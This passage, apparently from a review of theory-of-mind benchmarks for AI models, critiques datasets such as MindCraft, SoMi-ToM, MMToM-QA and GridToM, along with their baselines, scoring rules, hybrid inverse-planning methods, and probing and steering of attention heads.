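No older model has a score on the newer clips. Bortoletto and colleagues compare MToMnet with five earlier systems, but they reuse the 2021 figures for all five. Running the 2021 model on the new clips, or MToMnet on the 26 videos that Fan and colleagues held out, would give the first direct comparison.

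### Tests that would settle it

Researchers could answer most of these questions with the existing recordings. The easiest step would be to publish stronger baselines beside every score. On BOSS, one baseline would predict the most common label for the context at that point in the video. On TBD, one would always answer "null", and another would mark an update for everyone present whenever an object moves. If a model cannot beat these baselines, its score is not evidence that it reads people.

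The next step is to change the splits. Training on nine BOSS pairs and testing on the tenth, with each pair taking a turn as the test pair, would show whether a model can infer the beliefs of people it has never seen. Testing on new contexts is harder, because a network can't be expected to predict the label "lemon" if that label was missing from its training data, and a tool such as the hammer may go with only one context. Researchers could hold out contexts whose tools also appear in other contexts, and score only the frames in which people have a tool in mind. For TBD, the minimum is to keep each video in one set, as Fan and colleagues did. A stricter split would also keep each of the 12 participants in only one set.

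The most direct test for BOSS is to give a model the boxes without the people. All the published ablations include the video, so nobody knows how much of the 73.6% the boxes could earn alone. Three versions would separate the possibilities:

1. **Boxes from the first frame only.** The model knows which objects are present but not what anyone does with them.
2. **Boxes from every frame.** The model can also see when someone moves an object.
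3. **Boxes and people.** The model receives everything, including good recordings of gaze and hands if they exist.

If the first version scored close to 73%, the objects in view would explain nearly the whole result. A large gain in the second would show that the network mostly identifies the object someone has picked up. Only a gain in the third, on frames where nobody has yet touched a tool, would show that the network learns something from where people look and how they move.

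A further check would use pairs who made different choices in the same context. Suppose two choosers have the same magazine and tools in front of them, and one picks the marker while the other picks the scissors. A model that reads people should give different answers for the two before either reaches for a tool. If it gives the same answer for both, it is relying on the magazine.

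## What do collaborative tasks in virtual worlds reveal about partners' beliefs?

Video game software logs every action, whereas researchers studying a filmed interaction have to work out from the recording what happened and who could have seen it. Researchers can also stop the game to ask the players what they think. Several datasets use these advantages, mostly with players who build things together in Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks. Unlike the pairs in BOSS, these players can write to each other, so a model can find many of the answers in their messages.

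### MindCraft: stopping the game to ask

For *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) recorded 100 games in which two people had to make a target material, such as an emerald block. Each player saw only part of the recipe. One might know how to make yellow wool but not what it was for, while the other knew that it went into the next material but not how to make it. In some games, the players also had different tools, and each tool worked only on certain blocks. They could communicate only through the game's text chat. In a pilot study, pairs with the same recipes and tools exchanged about 10 messages per game, and pairs who differed in both exchanged about 28.

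Every 75 seconds, the game paused until both players had answered three questions in a pop-up window. The questions were paired across players, so that each player's view of their partner could be compared with the partner's own answer.

| Type of question | One player answers about themselves | The other answers about their partner |
|---|---|---|
| Completed task | Have you made blue wool? | Has the other player made blue wool? |
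| Knowledge | Do you know how to make yellow wool? | Does the other player know how to make it? |
| Current task | What are you making right now? | What is the other player making right now? |

Players could express doubt by answering "maybe" to the first two types of question, which the spoken labels in BOSS don't allow. Direct questions also reveal beliefs that players wouldn't think to mention. But an average game lasted just over seven minutes and included only about four rounds of questions, so the data record players' beliefs only at those few points.

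The questions may also have affected how the players communicated. Pairs who agreed about a completed task exchanged more messages after the question than pairs who disagreed, but not before it. Bara and colleagues think the players who agreed went on to elaborate their plan. The question could also have prompted some of those messages, and measuring how many would require games without the interruptions.

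As the players worked, their answers about the current task matched more often, rising from about 12% at the start of a game to over 60% by the end. Answers about completed tasks matched about 80% of the time throughout, presumably because players could see the finished blocks.

### Predicting a partner's answers

To test a model, the researchers put it in the place of one player. It receives that player's part of the recipe, view of the game and chat up to that moment, then answers the questions about the partner. The correct answer is whatever the partner said about themselves.

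The score is a weighted F1, in which each answer's F1 counts in proportion to how often that answer is correct. Unlike macro F1, it rewards a program for always giving a common answer. In *Multimodal LLM for Theory of Mind Modeling in Collaborative Tasks*, a master's thesis from Stuttgart, Thewes (2024) calculated the scores for random and constant answers. Thewes also tested Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, after connecting it to a video encoder and training it on the games. The table gives scores out of 100.

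| System | Completed task | Knowledge | Current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 38.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 |
| Most common answer every time | 35.0 | 54.1 | 5.3 |
| Best networks of 2021 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 8.5 |
| Thewes's model with video | 64.8 | 58.8 | 32.6 |
| Thewes's model with random noise instead of video | 66.1 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| People | 67.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 |

On the knowledge questions, the language model slightly outscored people, but matching people here is poor evidence of understanding what a partner knows, because people scored only 3.9 points more than a program that always answers "yes". If "yes" is correct 67% of the time, that program gets an F1 of 0.80 on "yes" and 0 on everything else, for a weighted score of about 54. The 2021 networks scored lower than this. Small differences between these scores mean little, because the human and 2021 figures come from the original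 100 games and the others from a later set of about 160.

The questions about the current task are more informative because they have 21 possible answers, and giving the same answer every time does not score well. On these questions, the language model scored far higher than the earlier networks but still 13 points below people.

Replacing the video with random noise made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it must have relied on the recipes and the chat. Bara and colleagues had concluded that what players see matters more than what they write, since their best network on each type of question used video without chat. But on two of the three types, that network beat the best chat-only network by less than half a point. Thewes suspects that the video encoder missed the few frames that mattered, because it sampled short clips at regular intervals. Better sampling might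 make the video useful, but a model can evidently come close to human scores on two types of question without it.

### Predicting what a partner doesn't know

A good partner would notice what the other person lacks and supply it. Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*, turned this into a prediction task, using the MindCraft games and 60 new ones. They represent a complete plan as a graph, in which V is the set of materials and E is the set of arrows from ingredients to products. Player i starts with some of the arrows, Eᵢ, and player j with others, Eⱼ, and together they have them all. The model takes the place of player i and makes two predictions:

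- **Its own missing knowledge**, E \ Eᵢ, meaning every arrow in the full plan that player i was not given.
- **Its partner's missing knowledge**, E \ Eⱼ, meaning every arrow that player j was not given.

The second prediction is much easier because the model only has to mark which of its own arrows its partner lacks. For the first, it has to consider every possible arrow between materials. With eight materials, there are 56 possible arrows, and most of them are not in the plan. The difference in difficulty therefore has little to do with whose knowledge is easier to infer. A model may also do well on the second prediction by giving the same answer every time. If a partner lacked half of the model's arrows, marking all of them as missing would score 67.

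The researchers tested whether modelling the partner's mind would help a model predict missing knowledge. They first trained networks to answer the MindCraft questions and to recognise the purpose of each chat message, such as asking or giving an order. They then gave those networks' internal features to the prediction model. The table gives the average F1 per game.

| Model | Own missing knowledge | Partner's missing knowledge |
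|---|---|---|
| 2023 model without these features | 19.8 | 68.8 |
| With the most helpful features | 22.2 | 74.7 |
| With all the features | 20.0 | 72.1 |
| Thewes's language model, without these features | 75.6 | 78.8 |

The most helpful features raised the first score by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and the second by 5.9, which was. Using all the features together added less. Adding the features also meant adding training data and networks, so even the significant gain may not have come from information about beliefs. A fairer control would add networks of the same size, trained to predict something about the game unrelated to the partner's mind.

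In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (2024), Bortoletto and colleagues built the graph structure of the plans into the model. The model became much better at predicting its own missing knowledge, and the belief features helped less. They concluded that these features more likely captured patterns in the data with no visible connection to theory of mind. According to Thewes's thesis, their best score for a player's own missing knowledge was 58.4, compared with 28.4 for the 2023 model, but their score for the partner's missing knowledge was lower (56.5 against 66.8). The thesis's figures for the 2023 model differ from those in the original paper, so comparisons between the studies are approximate. Still, the 30-point gain from representing the plan better is far larger than any gain from the belief features.

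The language model's high scores support the same conclusion. It had no separate belief features, yet fine-tuning raised its score on its own missing knowledge from 1.6 to about 75. Part of that rise came from learning the required answer format. The model can also often find the missing recipes in the chat. In an example from the thesis, the partner writes that blue and red make orange, and that red comes from emerald and redstone. These are the two recipes the model has to name, and it can find them by comparing the messages with its own list, without considering what its partner believes.

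A deeper problem with treating these scores as a measure of theory of mind is that the correct answer depends on what the game gave each player at the start, so it stays the same after the partner learns a missing recipe. A model that detected this learning and removed the recipe from its list of missing ones would lose points. Bara, Ma and colleagues count the model's less frequent changes of prediction during a game in favour of their belief features. Stable predictions are desirable when the answer is fixed, but a model of what someone currently knows ought to change when that person learns something.

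The researchers tested only whether systems can predict what their partners lack, though they hope future systems will also tell the partners. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) treats using beliefs to plan an intervention as a further ability.

### SoMi-ToM: a player's view and a spectator's view

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had three copies of GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, play Minecraft together as Jack, Jane and John. (This is a different Fan from the one who led the work on TBD.) In 35 tasks, they had to make items such as boats, doors and pickaxes. In 15 of the tasks, Jane had secret instructions to hinder the others, for example by talking about irrelevant things or taking away the crafting table.

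The benchmark has 1,225 multiple-choice questions with three options each, annotated by experts. They ask for different inferences depending on the point of view:

- **First person (1,050 questions, 363 images).** The model takes the place of one player during the game and says which materials or tools a player has now. It receives screenshots, the conversation and the results of that player's own actions. The game does not show it the results of the others' actions, so it has to infer what they have from what they say and do.
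- **Third person (175 questions, 35 videos).** The model watches a whole game, which lasts about four and a half minutes on average. It then names the group's final goal, who made the first item of some kind, or what a particular player did. Subtitles show everyone's messages and the results of everyone's actions.

To answer the first-person questions, a model must keep a running count from incomplete information. If Jack has 12 planks and makes a crafting table from four of them, he has eight left. The third-person questions need no such count, and the finished item usually reveals the goal. But the model has to follow a long video and tell the players apart.

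| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Average of the models | 49.9% | 66.9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40.1 | 26.4 |
| Gap for the five models tested on both, reasoning step by step | 37.1 | 16.0 |

The two published gaps are not quite comparable. The first-person average uses only results from models told to reason step by step, while the third-person average combines results with and without that instruction and includes two small video models that were not in the first-person test. The last row, calculated from the published scores, corrects for these differences and shows a larger contrast. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gaps describe an earlier generation. The human scores come from 21 people who answered a fifth of the questions.

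Much of the gap between models and people on first-person questions is unrelated to understanding other minds. A third of these questions ask about the player whose place the model has taken, and the models averaged 54.6% on them, 37 points behind people. They were 41 points behind on questions about the other players. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's first-person score from 35.6% to 59.5%, which also suggests that arithmetic was a large part of the difficulty.

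In some of the errors, models did confuse what a player intended with what happened. A player might announce that he will collect three logs and later mention that he has two. Models often still answered three, even though they had been told in their instructions that a command to collect something might not succeed. In the videos, they sometimes mistook an early step, such as collecting logs, for the final goal, or confused Jack with John.

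The wording of the questions can mislead. They ask what the model believes Jack has, but the experts based the answers on the game's record of his possessions. A model therefore has to infer the state of the world, and it gets no credit for working out that Jack is mistaken about it. No question asks whether Jane is secretly working against the others, which would have tested more directly whether a model can read someone's intentions.

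### Thinking aloud in a simulated house

Van Groenestijn and colleagues at Delft tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo) on 94 think-aloud recordings. The 13 participants had shared the simulated house with a robot dog that carried objects around at random. The researchers asked each model to list every change in where the participant believed an object was, using a transcript of the spoken thoughts, the video, or both together.

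The researchers had no list of correct changes to compare the answers with, so they measured how well the lists agreed with each other. Two entries matched if they gave the same object and place within 15 seconds, and agreed on whether the person thought the object was there. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

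If two lists disagree on 40% of their entries and chance would produce 80% disagreement, alpha is 0.5. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Lists compared | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Same model, transcript against transcript and video | 0.61 |
| Same model, transcript against video | 0.02 |
| Different models, transcript only | 0.52 |
| Different models, video only | 0.03 |

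The models agreed moderately well when they could read a transcript of the participants' thoughts, but hardly at all when they had only the video. The video-only condition is the real test of inferring beliefs, because a transcript in which someone says that the soup is in the laundry room leaves little to infer. Measured against a list made from the transcript, a rough substitute for the missing answers, the models did barely better than chance on video alone.

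The models often didn't recognise the objects in the video, so their failure at this task does not show that they couldn't reason about beliefs. Given the video, GPT-4o named both objects that the person had to move in only 2% of recordings, compared with 80% when given the transcript. It received at most one frame in 50. The video showed the scene from the participant's viewpoint, so no model could see the person's face or posture. Four people tried the video-only task on 16 recordings, and their lists agreed with the models' lists only slightly more than expected by chance (0.04). The study does not report how well those people agreed with each other, which would have shown whether anyone can do the task from the video.

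### Whose answer counts as the truth?

Suppose Jack set out to collect three logs, got only two and hasn't noticed. The table shows the correct answer to "How many logs does Jack believe he has?" under each study's rule.

| Study | What settles the correct answer | Answer for Jack |
|---|---|---|
| MindCraft | What the player says when the game stops | Three |
| Collaborative plan acquisition | What the game gave the player at the start | None |
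| SoMi-ToM, first person | The game's record, as annotated by experts | Two |
| SoMi-ToM, third person | What experts saw in the video | Two, if they noticed the result in the subtitles |
| Delft study | Nothing, since predictions are only compared with each other | Undetermined |

Only MindCraft's rule gives the answer that matches what Jack believes. But its scoring rarely depends on mistakes like his, because models have to match what players say about themselves, and people are seldom wrong about which blocks they have made or what they are making.

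The mistakes are more likely in the other half of each pair, where players answer about their partners. If one player says her partner has not made blue wool and the game's log shows that he has, she has a false belief. A similar moment when she saw him make it would serve as a true-belief control. MindCraft includes both the answers and the logs, so researchers could collect such cases and test whether a model predicts the player's answer in each.

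## What do simulated scenes with known beliefs show?

MindCraft took its belief labels from the players' own answers. Researchers can instead script a scene in a simulator and label beliefs by rule. For example, if the program closes a door between an agent and an event, the agent can't see the event, and this determines the belief label. Researchers don't have to guess beliefs from a recording or interrupt anyone to ask. They can also rerun the scene with one detail changed, such as whether the door is open, so every false-belief story can have a matching true-belief control.

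Simulations determine an agent's beliefs by assuming that it believes what it sees. Unlike a real person, a simulated agent registers everything in its view and never forgets it. A high score on simulated scenes therefore shows at most that a system can work out what an observer who notices and remembers everything would believe.

A system can infer an agent's belief from what the agent saw (forward inference) or from what the agent does (backward inference). The household tests below depend mostly on backward inference, and a test called GridToM depends on forward inference.

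### Which beliefs would make a detour sensible?

Bayesian inverse planning is the standard method for reasoning backward from actions. It assumes that people choose roughly the best actions for getting what they want, given what they believe, and then identifies the beliefs and desires that would make the observed actions sensible.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested it on animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the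 Mexican truck behind the building, a false belief about a truck that never appears in the scene.

For a single action, the model's formula is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the student's desires, S the situation and P what he sees. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he looks. From right to left, the factors represent how plausible the initial beliefs, desires and situation are, what he would see in that situation, how seeing it would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to act as he did. Pr(P | S) encodes the assumption that the student perceives everything in his line of sight.

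The model allows for imperfect choices. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the expected benefit minus the cost of walking, and a larger β means a more consistent chooser. Suppose that β is 1, a Mexican lunch is worth 10 to the student and a Korean one 6. Walking to the Korean truck costs 1, walking behind the building costs 3, and going there and back to the Korean truck costs 5. These numbers are made up for illustration. An observer who sees him start the detour can compare two beliefs:

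| | He expects the Mexican truck behind the building | He expects an empty space |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the detour | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Value of going straight to the Korean truck | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Probability of the detour | e⁷ ÷ (e⁷ + e⁵) = 0.88 | e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁵) = 0.018 |
| Probability of the belief beforehand | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the belief after seeing the detour | 0.98 | 0.02 |

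Each number in the last row is the product of the two numbers above it, scaled so that the row adds up to 1. If the observer had given the first belief only a 10% chance beforehand, the detour would still have raised that chance to 84%.

This calculation assumes that the student's taste is known. If he is equally likely to prefer Korean food, with the two values swapped, there are four combinations of belief and desire. The detour has a probability of 0.88 if he wants Mexican food and expects that truck, and 0.018 under each of the other three combinations. After the detour is observed, the first combination therefore has a probability of 94%, so a single detour is evidence about both what he wants and what he believes.

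Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version of the model that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief judgements (−0.02). But a simple formula that used only the direction the student moved, with weights fitted to the data, predicted the belief judgements about as well as the full model (0.77). The formula did much worse on desires (0.62) and in a second experiment, where people had to infer the positions of hidden food carts from someone's path (0.61 against the model's 0.91). A single kind of belief question may therefore not distinguish reasoning about minds from reading the direction of movement.

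### Household searches in MMToM-QA

The original method needs a hand-built planner for each small world. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the planner with a language model so the method could handle household scenes. Its benchmark has 134 videos, averaging 1,462 frames each, of a simulated person searching an apartment for everyday objects. A text describes the rooms and the person's actions, and each of the 600 questions has two options.

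Every belief question includes an assumed goal. In one example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that holds chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine, and the question is whether she thinks there is a cupcake inside if she has been trying to get one. The right answer is yes, because otherwise she would have little reason to open the cabinet. She may not have wanted a cupcake in the simulation, so the right answer is the belief that would best explain her behaviour if she had. The goal questions require the reverse inference, about what the person wants, and some of them state a belief first.

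The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people, GPT-4V (OpenAI's multimodal model) and the best version of Jin and colleagues' method.

| Type of question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the object is in the container the person is about to open | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Belief: the object is not in that container | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Belief: the person passed a container earlier and has not gone back | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
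| Goal, when the person has a true belief | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Goal, when the person has a false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| Goal, after the person opens a container and takes nothing | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Goal, judged from where the person is heading | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |

GPT-4V scored well below the 50% expected from guessing on three question types, so it was following a wrong rule rather than guessing. On the first two types, it seems to have reported what was in the container instead of what the person thought was there. When someone saw what was in a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V usually still named one of the objects inside as the person's goal.

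The belief questions also have a weakness, because a program could get all 300 right without keeping a record of what the person has seen. In the first two types, the right answer is always that the person thinks the object is in the container, and in the third, it is always that the person thinks it is not. The program would only need to make the sensible assumption that people expect to find their goal where they are heading and not in places they passed by.

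BIP-ALM, the hybrid method, first converts the video and text into a list of facts and actions, such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "walk towards the kitchen". It then scores each combination of goal g and belief b:

P(g, b | facts, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ P(aₜ | g, bₜ) × P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ)

The product runs over the steps of the video, where sₜ stands for the facts and aₜ for the action at step t. The language model supplies P(aₜ | g, bₜ), the probability that someone with goal g and belief bₜ would take action aₜ, so it does not need to answer the question about the person's mind.

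The comparison with GPT-4V somewhat favours BIP-ALM because its language model was trained on another 1,000 videos from the same simulator. But training a video model, Video-LLaMA 2, on those videos did not raise its overall score above chance, so familiarity with the simulator does not explain all of BIP-ALM's lead. Planning programs also generated the behaviour in the videos, which suits a method that assumes people plan. Jin and colleagues therefore had three people control the simulated person in two new apartments, and report that the method also worked on those recordings.

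People scored higher on this test from the text alone (82.5%) than from the video alone (68.9%), partly because the video doesn't show what is inside containers or behind obstacles. From video alone, BIP-ALM scored 61.2% and GPT-4V scored 46.0%.

### Helping, hindering and lying in MuMA-ToM

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to two people who may help or hinder each other. It has 225 simulated interactions and 900 questions with three options each. The questions are divided equally among beliefs, social goals and beliefs about the other person's goal. The text and the video contain different parts of the story, so a system needs both.

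In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to help, she presumably believed the beer was on the table. In the test question, however, she was trying to hinder him, and the system must identify where she is least likely to have thought the beer was. The answer is the coffee table, since she would not knowingly have sent him to the right place. The same events support opposite conclusions about her belief, depending on her intention, so a system that only reports where the beer is cannot handle both versions.

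People averaged 93.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.4% and GPT-4o 50.6%. Most models could answer the belief questions when the person was helping but failed when the person was hindering.

Shi and colleagues' hybrid method, LIMP, scored 76.6%. For each answer option, it proposes a belief, a social goal and a belief about the other person's goal. In a step called inverse planning, GPT-4o then estimates how likely every action and remark would be if that option were true, and LIMP multiplies the estimates. Two further tests show that the gain comes from inverse planning. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% when it received a correct list of everyone's actions, so misreading the video was not its main problem, and LIMP scored 55.3% without inverse planning. Shi and colleagues explain that language models are much better at writing a lie for someone who wants to mislead than at recognising that someone has lied.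 Inverse planning lets GPT-4o judge what someone who wants to mislead would say, instead of having to spot the lie directly.

### Automating the method

Jin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues decided by hand which mental states their methods should consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had a language model make this choice for each question. AutoToM starts with as few mental variables as possible, looks only at the last moment of the story, and calculates the probability of each answer. It then judges its own model M of the situation:

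U = −H(answer) − α × (number of mental variables in M)

H is entropy, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. If U is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier moment and tries again.

In one written example, a monkey damages some roses in a flower shop without the florist's knowledge, and the question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes the roses, what she might have seen and what she might believe, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04. The model's score, U, is the negative of their sum, −0.733, which is below the required −0.693. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. She is arranging the roses into a bouquet for a customer, which she would be unlikely to do if she thought they were damaged.

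This procedure favors confident answers whether or not they are correct, so AutoToM can stop early with a wrong answer if the language model's estimates are bad. It still averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, three of them text-only, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when the researchers specified the variables.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes another hybrid, in which a small model trained on simulated household behaviour guides a larger model's estimates. In the most recent comparison, *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (2026), Liao, Shen and colleagues developed PIP-ToM, which keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. It uses these records to raise or lower the likelihood of each answer, so an event nobody told Kevin about cannot count as evidence of what he believes.

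| System | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| LIMP | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 63.6 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8 | 85.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 95.5 | 94.6 |

BIP-ALM and LIMP each do well on the benchmark their developers built them for and poorly on the other. The GPT-4o and AutoToM figures come from Zhang and colleagues. They gave both systems the same written summary of the video and text, so the comparison shows how much AutoToM's method helps with reasoning about a described scene, but not whether it helps with interpreting video. Liao and colleagues list a higher MMToM-QA score for AutoToM (83.0).

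PIP-ToM scores slightly above the human averages with GPT-5.4 and almost as high with the much older GPT-4o, so the method evidently contributes most of the ability these benchmarks measure. But part of the method is a set of fixed rules, some written for particular tasks, that determine which evidence is relevant to each kind of question. Testing it on new kinds of question would show how well those rules generalise.

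Without any added method, GPT-5.4 got 98.0% on MMToM-QA's belief questions but only 49.7% on its goal questions, no better than guessing. A system with a working model of how beliefs and goals produce actions should be able to infer both from what people do. The gap fits a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-5.4 has learned that people look for things where they expect to find them.

### One door, two stories

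Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, wanted scenes that leave no doubt about what each agent saw. They point out that the video alone in MMToM-QA does not show whether the person noticed a plate. Their dataset, GridToM, uses a flat map seen from above, with three coloured rooms and two triangles as agents.

The white agent goes into the red room while the yellow agent watches from the corridor. The yellow agent then enters the green room. While it is there, the white agent moves from the red room to the purple one. The question is which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in. The answer is purple if the yellow agent left its door open and so saw the move, and red if it closed the door.

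Combining 27 maps, two starting positions, two starting orientations and six orders of visiting the rooms gives 648 scenes. Each scene has an open-door and a closed-door version, which gives 1,296 pairs of video and text. Li and colleagues used 500 scenes for testing and the other 148 to study the models' internal workings. The models received seven of the roughly 40 frames in each video.

The table gives the scores on this first-order question when the models received video and text. "Both" is the share of scenes in which a system answered both versions correctly.

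| System | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 | 43.8 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |

A program that always named the red room, where the white agent went first, would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true beliefs. GPT-4o also scores close to 0% on true beliefs, though on false beliefs alone, it and Doubao (a model from the Chinese company ByteDance) would seem as good as people. Flipping a coin for each answer would get both versions right 25% of the time, more often than any of the five models.

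Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on patterns learned from false-belief tests. In those stories, a character who leaves before something moves usually ends up mistaken, so a model may give that answer without checking the door. GPT-4V made the opposite error on MMToM-QA, where it tended to report the true state of the world. Each error produces a nearly perfect score on half of a test, the false-belief questions in the first case and the true-belief questions in the second.

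GridToM also has a second-order question about where the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes it is. In the false-belief versions, the yellow agent opens or closes its door just as the white agent leaves, without the white agent realising. The next table gives the second-order scores, again with both video and text.

| System | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
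| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 50.0 | 45.2 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 56.9 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 48.7 | 39.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.3 | 37.8 | 15.4 |

The second-order scores need more caution. In the paper's printed examples of the true-belief versions, the answer is red when the white agent sees an open door and purple when it sees a closed one, the reverse of what the stories imply. People could hardly have scored 99.9% if the answers used for scoring were reversed, so the mistake is probably only in the examples. The models' score on second-order true beliefs is also given as 0% in the paper's text but 50% in its table.

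### What video and text contribute

Li and colleagues also tested the models with only the video or only the text. The table covers the first-order questions. The Doubao and DeepSeek models differ between the two conditions.

| System | Video only: true belief | False belief | Both | Text only: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
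| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 100.0 | 14.2 |
| Doubao | 46.6 | 55.8 | 7.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek | 55.6 | 44.0 | 2.8 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 50.8 | 48.2 | 0.4 | 40.8 | 56.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.2 | 48.6 | 5.2 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 14.8 |

Given only the video, GPT-4o named the white agent's real location in 69.6% of both the open-door and the closed-door scenes. If every reply named one of the two rooms, its answer changed in the right direction in 5.6% of scenes and in the wrong direction in another 5.6%. The same calculation gives nearly equal figures for the other four models, so none of them shows clear signs of using the door.

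This failure may be one of perception rather than of reasoning about beliefs. Li and colleagues also asked simple questions about which agents were present and which rooms they entered. Given both video and text, GPT-4o and Doubao answered only about 76% of these correctly, compared with 99.9% for people.

The text makes the task much easier because it states that the yellow agent left the door open and "can see everything happening outside the green room". A model only has to combine this with where the white agent went. Doubao's text model did so every time. Llama-3.3-70B, which Li and colleagues tested only on text, scored 0% on true beliefs and 100% on false ones, the same scores it would get by always naming the first room.

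People's score of 84.6% on true beliefs from video alone has a different explanation. In GridToM, an agent behind an open door sees everything outside its room, whereas someone in a real room sees only what is in line with the doorway. Li and colleagues had told participants that closed doors block the view, but the video did not show that open doors reveal everything. Some participants evidently concluded that the yellow agent could not have seen the move. With the door closed, ordinary intuition gives the same answer as the simulator's rule, and people scored 99.8%. Their errors with the open door may therefore have been reasonable judgements that were marked wrong under that rule.

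### Reading beliefs from attention heads

A model may contain information that it does not use in its answers. To look for such information, Li and colleagues studied the attention heads of LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. Attention heads are small units, many in each layer, that gather information from different parts of the input. Each one outputs a list of numbers.

For every head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from those numbers whether a statement about an agent's belief is correct:

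P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(x · θ + b)))

Here x is the head's output, and training sets the weights θ and the constant b. Probes on many heads in the middle and later layers did much better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while those in the first layers did not. In one late head of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the outputs formed four separate groups, according to whether the statement was correct from the agent's point of view and from that of an observer who sees everything.

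The probes show that a simple calculation can extract belief-related information from the model, but not that the model uses it. LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered both versions correctly in only 0.8% of scenes, although its heads separated the cases well.

The results also do not show that the information is about a belief. For the first-order false-belief stories, the positive examples used video from the agent's viewpoint, with everything behind the closed door masked, while the negative examples used the full view. A probe could tell them apart by detecting whether part of the picture was masked. Using the full view in every example, and changing only the door and the statement, would remove this clue. Testing the probe on scenes where the agent can't see for a different reason, such as facing away, would show whether it had learned more than how GridToM depicts a door.

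### Steering the heads

Changing the heads gives better evidence that they affect the answers. Li and colleagues selected those with the most accurate probes and, while the model was answering, pushed their outputs in the direction the probe associated with a correct belief:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

The number σ measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the steering strength. The model needs no further training. The table gives first-order scores before and after steering.

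| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and text | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 |

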